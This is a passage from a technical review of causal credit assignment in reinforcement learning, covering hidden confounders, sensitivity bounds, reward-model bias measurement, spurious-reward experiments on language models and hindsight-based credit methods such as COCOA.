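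The experimental conditions favoured the network. It was trained with the hidden variable's true value as its target, which would be unavailable if the confounder were really hidden. The variable was also binary and constant within an episode, and the experiments used only three to five random seeds. da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that the network identified the variable in every episode, and they credit this to combining many weak hints. In the harder choice task, though, each hint is right only about 55 per cent of the time. A majority vote over 12 independent hints would be right in about 63 per cent of episodes, so the recorded rewards must have supplied much of the information.

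These experiments also probably don't test confounding. The standard agent responds only to its current observation, so by Schulte and Poupart's criterion the hidden variable does not confound its actions once we condition on that observation. Its value estimates are correct averages over the two kinds of episode, but they aren't specific to the kind it is in. The gain is real, and it comes from retaining evidence that a memoryless agent discards. It matters for credit because an action that is good in one kind of episode and bad in the other can have an average effect near zero.

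Another of their experiments uses confounded records. The program that made the logs chose doses, prices or advertising bids from a biased estimate of a hidden quantity that also determined the best action. A policy that used a noisy proxy for the quantity earned an average reward of 0.712, compared with 0.432 for one that ignored the proxy. Using the proxy also cut the average error in predicting a policy's value from 0.39 to 0.20. However, both policies learned by copying the logged actions, so most of the difference in reward may come from being able to vary the action at all. The predictions also remained weak, correlating at only about 0.17 with the true values.

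### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Often there is no measurement, instrument or proxy to work with. Sensitivity analysis then asks how strong a hidden cause would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst has only the bottom row of the shortcut log. The shortcut's success rate is 78/51, or about 1.53, times that of the standard route. Epidemiologists summarise the robustness of such a ratio RR, when it is above 1, by its E-value:

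E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.53 + √(1.53 × 0.53) ≈ 2.43

The E-value of 2.43 is a threshold for the strength of two links. The first is how many times more common the hidden factor is with one action than with the other, and the second is how many times the factor multiplies the success rate. If both are below 2.43, the factor cannot fully explain the observed ratio. More generally, links of strength x and y can inflate a ratio by at most xy/(x + y − 1), and the E-value is the strength at which two equal links could just produce the observed ratio.

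Task difficulty easily exceeds this threshold. Easy tasks make up 80 per cent of the shortcut episodes and 20 per cent of the others, a ratio of 4, and an easy task multiplies the success rate by up to 3. Together, these two effects could inflate the ratio of success rates by a factor of up to 4 × 3/(4 + 3 − 1) = 2, more than enough to turn a slight disadvantage for the shortcut into its recorded lead.

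How much confidence an E-value of 2.43 justifies therefore depends on whether any unrecorded factor could plausibly be that strong. The E-value is not a probability that the shortcut helps. If an agent chooses its route by judging the difficulty, we should expect a factor of that strength.

A second method, the marginal sensitivity model, limits only the link between the hidden factor and the action. It assumes that knowing the hidden factor would multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most Γ, so Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding. In the pooled log, the agent takes each route half the time, so each episode would normally have a weight of 2. With a hidden factor, the true weight could be anywhere from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ. The worst case for the shortcut gives its failures as much weight as possible and its successes as little, while keeping the total weight at 200. The best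 case does the reverse.

| Assumption about hidden causes | Possible lead of the shortcut |
|---|---|
| none (Γ = 1) | +27 points |
| odds change by at most a factor of 2 | at least +3.75 points |
| odds change by at most a factor of 4 | −21 to +54 points |
| no limit | −36.5 to +63.5 points |

The lead can disappear once Γ reaches about 2.23. Difficulty changes the odds by a factor of 4, so the third row is accurate and includes the true figure of −7.5. An analyst who assumed a limit of 2 would have been confident in the wrong answer.

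The last row assumes nothing about the hidden cause, so any task done by one route could have succeeded or failed by the other. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) attributes bounds of this kind to the economist Charles Manski and notes that they can be conservative. For two actions and a success-or-failure outcome, the range for the difference in success rates is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero, so it cannot show which action is better.

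### Bounds for long sequences of decisions

The uncertainty grows quickly when an agent makes many decisions. A common way to evaluate a new policy from old records is to multiply the weights of all the actions in an episode. If the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability at each step and Γ is 2, each weight could be wrong by a factor between 0.75 and 1.5. Over ten steps, the product could be wrong by a factor between about 0.06 and 58.

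Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the product. For a process that runs indefinitely, they weight each state by the ratio of the time the new policy would spend there to the time the old policy spends there. The weighted flow of visits into a state must match the state's own weight. These balance equations contain the old policy's action probabilities, which are unknown but limited by Γ. Any set of ratios that satisfies the equations for some permitted probabilities could be the true one, so the bounds are the lowest and highest average rewards that these sets give. Kallus and Zhou prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is compatible with the data and the assumptions.

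Kallus and Zhou's bounds rely on an assumption they call memoryless confounding. The hidden factor may be a fixed trait of each individual or drawn afresh at every step, but earlier actions must not influence it. The assumption could hold for a patient's background, but not for an unrecorded file that an agent damaged ten steps ago. Kallus and Zhou argue that the restriction is necessary because without it the bounds might have to widen exponentially with the number of steps.

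They tested the method on two small simulations. The first is a random walk between two states, in which the old policy's choices look evenly split but depend on a hidden variable that changes the odds by a factor of 3. With Γ set to 3, the bounds contained the true value of 1.5 in every version of the walk tested. The second is a 3 × 3 grid with a hidden wind. There, the estimated bounds stabilised as the record grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, though larger values of Γ tended to produce more bias when the record was short. Computing the bounds is a hard optimisation problem that they solve only approximately, and the method does not yet extend to infinite state spaces.

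Later work covers episodes with a fixed length. In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) derives worst-case bounds for hidden factors drawn independently at each step. He shows that the lower bounds become sharper if the analyst also uses knowledge of how the environment moves from state to state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a method that calculates values step by step as usual, but subtracts at each step a penalty for the worst effect a hidden factor of the assumed strength could have. The 2025 work on off-policy decision making gives bounds for sequential decisions that hold under any hidden confounding, however strong.

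The width of such a range can measure credit confidence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* treats a narrow range as a reason to trust an evaluation despite confounding, and a wide one as a reason to collect data that would resolve the uncertainty. This is sound only if the assumed limit on the confounder is right, as the second row of the shortcut table shows.

Bounds also help decide what to try next. Bareinboim and colleagues describe agents that first learn what they can from confounded records, using methods that allow for the confounding, and then refine their policies by experiment. Kallus and Zhou also recommend using their analysis to guide further data collection or a randomised trial, not to replace one. Assigning the shortcut by coin flip on about 1,470 tasks would measure the difference between routes with a standard error of 2.5 points, and no unrecorded property of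 the tasks could bias the result.

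## When the reward comes from some other feature of the behaviour

A coin flip can isolate the effect of a shortcut because the agent either takes it or doesn't. A language model's action is often a whole answer, which may be long, neatly formatted, flattering to the user and correct all at once. Drawing answers at random does not show which of these properties earned the reward.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and a program gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest.

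| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 20 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| Short | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The average reward over all 100 answers is 0.5, so long answers have a positive advantage and short ones a negative advantage. Training will therefore make the model's answers longer, although length is not part of the reward. The table is consistent with two explanations. Working at length may help the model find the answer, in which case length deserves this credit. Or the model may write more on questions it already knows how to solve, in which case the extra length is a by-product and more of it will not help.

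Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, use this argument to explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct answers, gave longer answers as training progressed. They suggest it may also explain why such models work too long on simple problems.

Many systems replace the checking program with a reward model, a language model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a score. That score may depend on length or flattery. An evaluator can test for this by giving the reward model two versions of one answer and comparing the scores, whereas most episodes can't be rerun with the same luck. However, it is hard to write a second version that differs in only one respect.

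### Measuring one attribute by rewriting

Comparing a reward model's average score for answers with and without an attribute can mislead, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. The raw shortcut log has the same flaw. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typing errors, the comparison will mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of the errors.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the quantity of interest as an average causal effect:

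E[R(x, y(1)) − R(x, y(0))]

Here R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and y(1) and y(0) are two versions of the answer that differ only in the attribute. The missing version is approximated by asking a language model, GPT-4o, to change only the attribute. But GPT-4o also corrects typos, so comparing the original with the rewrite counts the effect of those corrections as part of the attribute's effect.

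Their solution is to rewrite each answer twice. If the answer has the attribute, GPT-4o removes it and then puts it back, and the estimate is the second rewrite's score minus the first's. If the answer lacks the attribute, GPT-4o adds it and then removes it, and the estimate is the first rewrite's score minus the second's. GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so it has corrected the errors in both.

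One of their tests shows the correction at work. Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews, but only to reviews that began with a vowel. Beginning with a vowel should have no effect on the score. Two of the reviews scored as follows:

| Review | Original | Rewrite | Rewrite of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| begins with a vowel, has errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| begins with a consonant, no errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

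For the top review, the estimated effect of the opening vowel is −2 points with a single rewrite and 0 with the double rewrite. Across the dataset, the raw comparison and the single rewrite became more biased as the share of misspelled words grew, while the double rewrite stayed near zero.

In another test, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and resampled about 9,000 reviews to make length and positive sentiment increasingly correlated. As the correlation grew, the estimate from the raw comparison rose, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slowly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

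They prove that the method is unbiased, assuming that the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of everything else. The first assumption is plausible for typing errors but less so for length. A model asked to lengthen an answer has to add material, such as explanations or examples, that may be useful. The measured effect of length then includes the effect of that material.

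In one sample from their length experiment, a hastily typed list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134. The longer rewrite, which was also tidier, scored 0.174, and the version shortened again scored 0.163. The correction reduces the apparent effect of length from 0.040 to 0.010.

For several leading reward models, the double rewrite gave much smaller effects than the raw comparison for length, complexity and helpfulness, but larger ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the well-known bias of reward models towards long answers may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. One model they tested was designed to reduce another model's length bias. Measured by the double rewrite, the improvement was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have begun to penalise complexity. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost only about $60.

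Some attributes don't suit the method. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes negative, GPT-4o wrote one about folding them so that they are "annoyingly the same size". The method also measures only the reward model, not the model trained with it. Training can lengthen answers even when length has no effect on the score, as the table of long and short answers shows, and Reber and colleagues leave open how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to the trained model.

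### Training a reward model on causal contrasts

Rewriting can also supply training data. A reward model usually learns from pairs of answers with a label for the one that people preferred. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other, using the formula

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If people's preferred answers also tend to be longer, a model that scores length will fit the data almost as well as one that scores accuracy.

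Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to break such correlations by adding artificial pairs. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. A language model lists the attributes that should determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites answers to be better or worse on one of these attributes. An improved version gets a higher rank than the original, and a worsened version a lower one.
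3. Pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, get a new question that has nothing to do with either. Since neither answer is of any use, the label is a tie.
4. A filter keeps the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

The ties matter because more accurate answers are often longer, so the second step alone could still teach the model to reward length. When the question is unrelated, the answers still differ in length, but their difference in accuracy no longer counts. The tie therefore teaches the model not to reward length by itself, without anyone having to list the irrelevant attributes in advance.

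If Δ is the difference between the two scores in a pair, training minimises

−Σ log σ(Δ) − (λ/2) Σ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first sum covers pairs with a preferred answer, whose score comes first in Δ, and the second covers ties. Each tie contributes least when Δ is zero. The weight λ was 1 in the experiments. (The published formula has the opposite sign before the tie term, which must be a slip, since it would push tied scores apart.)

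Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with RRM, an earlier method that uses coarser artificial pairs. They used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two answers higher. Across six combinations of base model and scoring method, Crome's average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher. The gains were largest and most consistent on safety questions, at 6.5 to 12.4 points, but RRM was ahead on the hard chat questions in three of the six combinations.

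They also tested changes that don't affect a text's meaning, such as paraphrases or irrelevant additions. With one of the base models, Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change. But its ranking accuracy was still 19.8 per cent lower on the altered texts than on the original benchmark, compared with 21.5 per cent lower for RRM, so most of the fragility remains.

When each reward model picked the best of 32 answers written by another model, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 45 per cent of cases and RRM's in 22 per cent, with ties in the rest. This is an easier test than training a model on the scores, because training rewards the model for exploiting any remaining flaw in the scoring.

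Crome uses single rewrites, so the objection from Reber and colleagues applies to it. An "improved" answer may differ from the original in polish as well as accuracy. The ties partly offset this, as do the worsened answers, where the rewritten text ranks lower. The supporting theory assumes that causal attributes do not influence irrelevant ones, but Srivastava and colleagues themselves point out that a change in clarity can change length. The method also depends on a language model's judgement of which attributes should count. If its list omits one that people care about, the ties may train the reward model to ignore that attribute.

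### Right answers from faulty reasoning

In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known solution, so training doesn't need a reward model. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. But the program checks only the final answer, while the update reinforces all the reasoning that came before it. A model that guesses correctly, or makes two errors that cancel out, gets the full reward.

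Wen and colleagues argue that this training favours sound reasoning all the same. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is sound, α the probability of a right answer after sound reasoning, and β the same probability after faulty reasoning. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation s of the rewards in a group, so for large groups the average advantages are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/s

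faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/s

Sound reasoning becomes more likely whenever α is greater than β. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail, for instance when a bias from earlier training happens to produce right answers.

The result is about averages, so individual answers with faulty reasoning can still be rewarded. Suppose p is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2. Of 100 answers, 27 are right by sound reasoning and 14 are right by faulty reasoning. Sound reasoning has an average advantage of +1.0 and faulty reasoning one of −0.4, as the theorem requires. But each of the 14 right answers reached by faulty reasoning gets an advantage of +1.2, the same as each of the 27 sound ones. If training raised the probability of all right answers by the same factor until no wrong ones were left, about a third of the model's right answers would still rest on faulty reasoning. That share would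 fall only if sound methods carried over to new questions better than lucky errors do.

There is some evidence that they do. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, and had a smaller language model grade its reasoning. Among right answers, the average share with sound reasoning rose slowly throughout training. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right almost every time, but the grader still found flaws in the reasoning behind a substantial fraction of those right answers.

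This matters for a dispute about what such training achieves. A common measure, Pass@K, is the probability that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues had found that untrained models overtake trained ones as K grows. They concluded that training makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already reach, without adding new ones.

Wen and colleagues reply that Pass@K gives credit for luck. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even blind guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 per cent of the time. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt in which both the answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. If D of G sampled attempts meet both conditions, the estimate is

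CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n.

On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the untrained model caught up with the trained model when measured by Pass@K, but the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K for every K up to 1,024. Its lead was clearest on the 2025 problems, which were released after the untrained model's data cutoff. The models differed little on two easier problem sets, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

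The strength of this reply depends on how reliable the grader is. Wen and colleagues had it grade each solution several times, counted the votes in three ways, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They found that the untrained model reached many right answers through flawed reasoning. But they count reasoning as correct only if it is also complete, and the grader is itself a model trained to reason at length. It could therefore mark down brief but valid solutions, which untrained models may write more often. The main comparison also covers only one pair of models and only mathematics.

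Other work suggests that the effect depends on the task. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that training that rewards right answers can lower two measures of reasoning quality. On the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems, however, both measures improved as accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56. One went from 0.23 to 0.51 and the other from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper's explanation is that intermediate reasoning improves when a model cannot succeed without reasoning well.

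### Whether the reward caused the improvement

If a model's scores rise after a whole training run, an evaluator can likewise ask whether the information in the reward caused the rise. The natural control is to repeat the training with a reward that carries no information.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had specialised in mathematics. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

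| Reward | An answer earns 1 if it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority | matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | wins a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | puts something in the box for the final answer | 13.8 |

When a coin flip decided its reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained almost three quarters as much as it did with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the uninformative rewards or got worse. On the 2025 AIME problems, correct rewards were clearly better even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the other rewards changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

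Using random rewards instead of correct ones would have lost 7.7 points of the gain. This doesn't mean that the correct rewards contributed only 7.7 points, because, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks, the difference between the two outcomes doesn't show how the gain actually came about. The two kinds of reward seem to have worked partly in different ways.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28.0 per cent of those without. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90 per cent. Correct rewards also raised the share at first, but it then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

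These accuracy figures could be confounded, since the model might use code on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore forced every answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python. This raised the model's accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered the accuracy of one Llama model by 21.6 points. The format reward stopped helping when they gave it only for answers without Python. The incorrect reward still helped under the same restriction, so code cannot be the whole explanation.

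Other changes to the prompt had similar effects. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the same group reports that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the model's default prompt. Much of the apparent learning may therefore come from a poor starting measurement. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

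### Why a coin flip could improve a model

A random reward is unrelated to the answer, so its upward and downward pushes on a token's probability should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. Clipping stops an update from raising a token's probability once it is a set proportion, often 20 per cent, above its old value, or from lowering it once it is the same proportion below.

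For a token with probability 0.1, the clipping limits are 0.08 and 0.12, and both can take effect. For a token with probability 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08, and only the lower one can take effect because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping can therefore block decreases in a likely token's probability but never increases, so the model does more of what it already tended to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes writing code, which happens to help.

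When Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three different ways, random rewards no longer consistently raised code use or accuracy. Individual runs went up or down by chance. Their first version left the mechanism open, but in their February 2026 revision they attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping and say these gains need not reflect real improvements in ability.

Clipping explains why the model changes, but not why the change helps so much on these problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspect that Qwen had already seen the test. They gave models only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. A Llama model completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed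 none and answered 2 per cent correctly.

Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorisation rather than strong mathematical ability.

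The first part of their evidence shows convincingly that Qwen had memorised many of the problems. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, because random arithmetic is not only new to the model but also a different kind of task from competition mathematics. Long decimal calculations leave little room for a better choice of method, so a model that gained on competition problems by switching to a method it was already good at might also gain nothing on the arithmetic. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model for the link between memory and the gains, on the hypothesis that uninformative rewards switch the model to retrieving stored answers.

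Later replications complicate both explanations. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mainly changes how widely a model spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) finds that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of task other than the usual mathematics, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, describes a third explanation, that the untrained model is already strong at the task. This explanation rests on findings that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. The review calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

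*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) varies the model's prior knowledge by applying correct and random rewards to copies of one model saved at successive points in its original training. The earliest copies barely improved with either reward. Later ones improved with correct rewards but only weakly with random ones, though at some points in mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. How much a random reward improves a model therefore depends on what the model has already learned, so an evaluator cannot use a control run on one model to determine how much of another model's improvement to credit to its reward.

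## Separating the action's effect from luck in recorded episodes

Repeating a training run can show what the reward contributed overall, but an agent needs to assign credit to individual actions, usually with only the record of each episode. Several methods try to remove the effect of luck from these records by calculation. Researchers designed most of them to speed up training, so they usually test how fast the agent learns rather than whether each credit score is right.

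### What the usual baseline leaves in

Policy-gradient training already subtracts a baseline, the value V(s) of the state, from the return. This removes what one could have predicted before the action, so an agent gets no credit for starting in a good position. It doesn't remove the effects of chance after the action, including chance in the agent's own later choices.

In the coin example from Li and colleagues, the return is 100 or 0 by chance, plus 1 if the agent acts. If it acts half the time, V is 50.5 and there are four kinds of episode:

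| Agent | Coin | Return | Return minus V | Return minus the average for that side of the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts | heads | 101 | +50.5 | +0.5 |
| acts | tails | 1 | −49.5 | +0.5 |
| does not act | heads | 100 | +49.5 | −0.5 |
| does not act | tails | 0 | −50.5 | −0.5 |

With the usual baseline, the sign of the learning signal depends on how the coin lands. If the baseline takes the coin into account, every episode gives the correct advantage, so one episode of each kind would be enough.

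### Reasoning backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, reverse the usual question. Instead of predicting the outcome from the action, they ask how likely the action was, given the outcome. Let h(a | s, y) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it later reached outcome y. By Bayes' rule,

h(a | s, y) = P(y | s, a) π(a | s) / P(y | s)

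Dividing by π(a | s) gives the hindsight ratio:

h(a | s, y) / π(a | s) = P(y | s, a) / P(y | s)

A ratio of 1 means the outcome is as likely after this action as under the policy in general. The outcome then gives no information about which action the agent took, and the action gets no credit for it. A ratio above 1 means the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio below 1 means the action made it less likely.

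In the running example, the success rate is 0.9 with the action and 0.6 without it, and the agent takes the action half the time, so the overall success rate is 0.75. The agent takes the action in 60 per cent of the successes, so the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Multiplying the reward by the ratio minus 1 and averaging over all episodes gives 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15, which is the action's advantage.

For longer episodes, without discounting, the formula is

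A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + E[Σ (h(a | s, Sₖ)/π(a | s) − 1) Rₖ]

Here r(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, r̄(s) is its average under the policy, and Rₖ is the reward in Sₖ, the state reached k steps later. The immediate reward needs its own estimate because the hindsight distribution covers only later states (*Towards Causal Credit Assignment*, 2022). The formula averages over all episodes from s, whichever action the agent took there, so one episode can provide information about every available action. Any reward with a ratio of 1 is removed from the estimate, along with its noise.

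The program learns h by training a classifier to predict the action from the current state and a later one. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that this is easier than predicting future states, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. But the classifier's probability doesn't measure confidence in the credit, and neither does anything else in the method. An error in h also changes the ratio more when the action is rare. If π is 0.01, an error of 0.01 in h changes the ratio by 1. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) both address the difficulty of estimating these quantities in practice.

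A second version of the method conditions on the return z and multiplies it by 1 − π(a | s)/h(a | s, z). For a success in the running example, this factor is 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth. Harutyunyan and colleagues interpret it as the action's impact with the environment's randomness and the agent's later decisions held fixed. The ratio alone cannot support this counterfactual claim. If the action never does harm, the probability of necessity is one third. Redrawing the action from the policy would change it half the time and so undo one sixth of the successes, which matches the factor. Under Model B, which fits the same success rates, redrawing would undo two ninths of them.

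Harutyunyan and colleagues tested both versions on small artificial tasks, averaging over 100 runs. In one task, the first choice determines whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look alike and give random rewards. The state version performed best as the noise increased. The return version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because it had to model the noise. In another task, each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the two states have similar, noisy rewards. Both versions outperformed the ordinary policy gradient, but when the agent could not tell the two states apart, only the return version did.

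### When the outcome reveals the action

The ratio depends on how much detail the description of the outcome contains. If a later state reveals which action was taken, the classifier gives an h of 1 for that action and 0 for every other. When π is one half, the ratio for every later reward is then 2 for the action taken and 0 for the other, whether or not the action affected that reward.

*Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method loses its benefit entirely when every sequence of actions leads to a different state. A slightly simplified state-based version then makes exactly the same updates as REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method without a baseline. The updates are still correct on average, but luck affects them as much as it does in REINFORCE. In a single episode, they also violate Li and colleagues' requirement that an action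 with no causal effect receive no credit. Language-model agents are an extreme case, because their state normally includes a transcript of everything they have done.

The return version can fail more seriously. In the coin example, returns of 101 and 1 occur only when the agent acts, and returns of 100 and 0 only when it does not, so h is always 1. If the agent acts with probability p, the average update is proportional to

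p(1 − p) × [51(1 − p) − 50p]

when it should be proportional to p(1 − p) × 1. The bracket is negative whenever p is above about 0.505. Training would therefore keep the agent close to even odds, although acting is always better. The theorem behind the return version excludes this case, because it assumes that every return is possible after every action. Meulemans and colleagues report that the assumption matters in practice and that the return version is biased in many relevant environments.

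### Conditioning on the reward

Meulemans and colleagues' own method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), replaces the later state with a description u of the rewarding outcome. Its contribution coefficient is

w(s, a, u) = P(u | s, a)/P(u | s) − 1 = h(a | s, u)/π(a | s) − 1

where P(u | …) stands for the expected number of times that u occurs later in the episode. The update multiplies each later reward by the coefficient of every available action, so a coefficient of 0 removes the reward from that action's credit.

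If u contains everything needed to predict the reward, and the coefficients are exact, the gradient is unbiased. Any further detail in u can only add noise, which Meulemans and colleagues prove for a simplified case with one decision and one final reward. For example, an agent might be able to find the same treasure in a thousand slightly different states. Crediting actions for the exact state would make that state more likely and the other 999 less likely, although they are just as good. Conditioning on the reward instead treats all thousand states alike.

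However, two different objects may give the same reward. A second version of COCOA therefore trains a network to predict rewards and uses the features in its last hidden layer as u.

The main experiment takes place on a straight track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step, then collects apples and reaches a door that leads to a treasure if it has the key. With 100 steps between key and door, the random value of the apples makes the benefit of the key hard to detect. Meulemans and colleagues first calculated every quantity exactly. The reward version of COCOA then solved the task almost immediately, as fast as a method given the true action values, while both versions of hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE.

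Over 30 runs in which neural networks had to learn the quantities, both versions of COCOA still needed fewer episodes than any competing method. Their performance also stayed fairly stable as the distance to the door grew, while the other methods' performance fell. The state in this task records whether the agent has the key, so the older state version credits the key for every apple, whereas COCOA can learn that the key's coefficient for apples is 0. When the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple, the reward version did noticeably worse, but the feature version continued to perform well.

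Meulemans and colleagues designed this environment to isolate the problem, and its rewards take only a few values. If every state had its own reward, the reward would identify the state, and the old failure would return. An inaccurate classifier also biases the gradient. COCOA had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than competing methods even with significantly biased coefficients, but measuring this required the true gradient, which one can calculate only in a small environment. In larger environments, COCOA gives no estimate of its own error. Its coefficients compare averages over the environment's randomness, despite the word "counterfactual" in the method's full name. Meulemans and colleagues describe holding that randomness fixed as a possible extension.

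### A baseline that takes later information into account

Another approach leaves the reward as it is and improves the baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who joins a football game with children she doesn't know. She plays badly, but her team wins because her teammate Megan is excellent. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and Alice expected even odds, the usual baseline is 0 and each of her mistakes gets a push of +1. After the game, she knows how good Megan is. If a team with Megan wins 90 per cent of the time, the baseline should have been 0.8, which leaves a push of only 0.2.

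Let Φ be the later information that the baseline uses. The learning signal is then G − V(s, Φ), where V(s, Φ) is the average return from state s given Φ. Mesnard and colleagues require Φ to be independent of the action, given the state. To see why, consider what any baseline b(s, Φ) contributes to the average update in state s:

E[∇ log π(a | s) b(s, Φ)] = Σ_φ P(φ | s) b(s, φ) Σ_a P(a | s, φ) ∇ log π(a | s)

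If Φ is independent of the action, P(a | s, φ) equals π(a | s). The inner sum is then Σ_a ∇π(a | s), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so the baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. If Φ carries information about the action, the inner sum is generally not zero, and subtracting the baseline removes part of the action's real effect.

Suppose running a check raises an agent's chance of fixing a bug from 0.2 to 0.8, and the task succeeds exactly when the bug is fixed. A baseline that depends on whether the bug was fixed will equal the return in every episode. The learning signal is then always zero, so the agent learns nothing about a check that raises its success rate by 60 percentage points. The brake light in Schulte and Poupart's driving example causes the same problem, because it is also an effect of the action.

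Multiplying V(s, Φ) by π(a | s)/P(a | s, Φ) corrects for dependent information. If the agent runs the check half the time, a fixed bug then gives a signal of +0.375 after a check and −1.5 without one, and the average update is right again. But the correction works only if Φ never rules out an action the policy might have taken, and the ratio can add more noise than the baseline removes. Hindsight credit assignment is a special case of this corrected form.

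Mesnard and colleagues prove that when the independence condition holds, the signal has no more variance than it would with the usual baseline. An inaccurate estimate of V(s, Φ) does not bias the signal, because the derivation holds for any function b. The hard part is finding a suitable Φ. A designer may know of one, such as the weather or another player's simultaneous move. Otherwise, a program can learn a summary of the rest of the episode under a constraint that keeps out information about the action.

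A third option is to infer the hidden noise from what happened, as with a structural causal model. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the model is perfect, a single random draw of the inferred noise is independent of the action.

An evaluator can partly check the independence condition by training a classifier to predict the action from s and Φ. If the classifier predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities do, the baseline may be biased. Passing this check rules out one source of error but doesn't give a margin of error for the credit.

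### Comparing returns at the same level of luck

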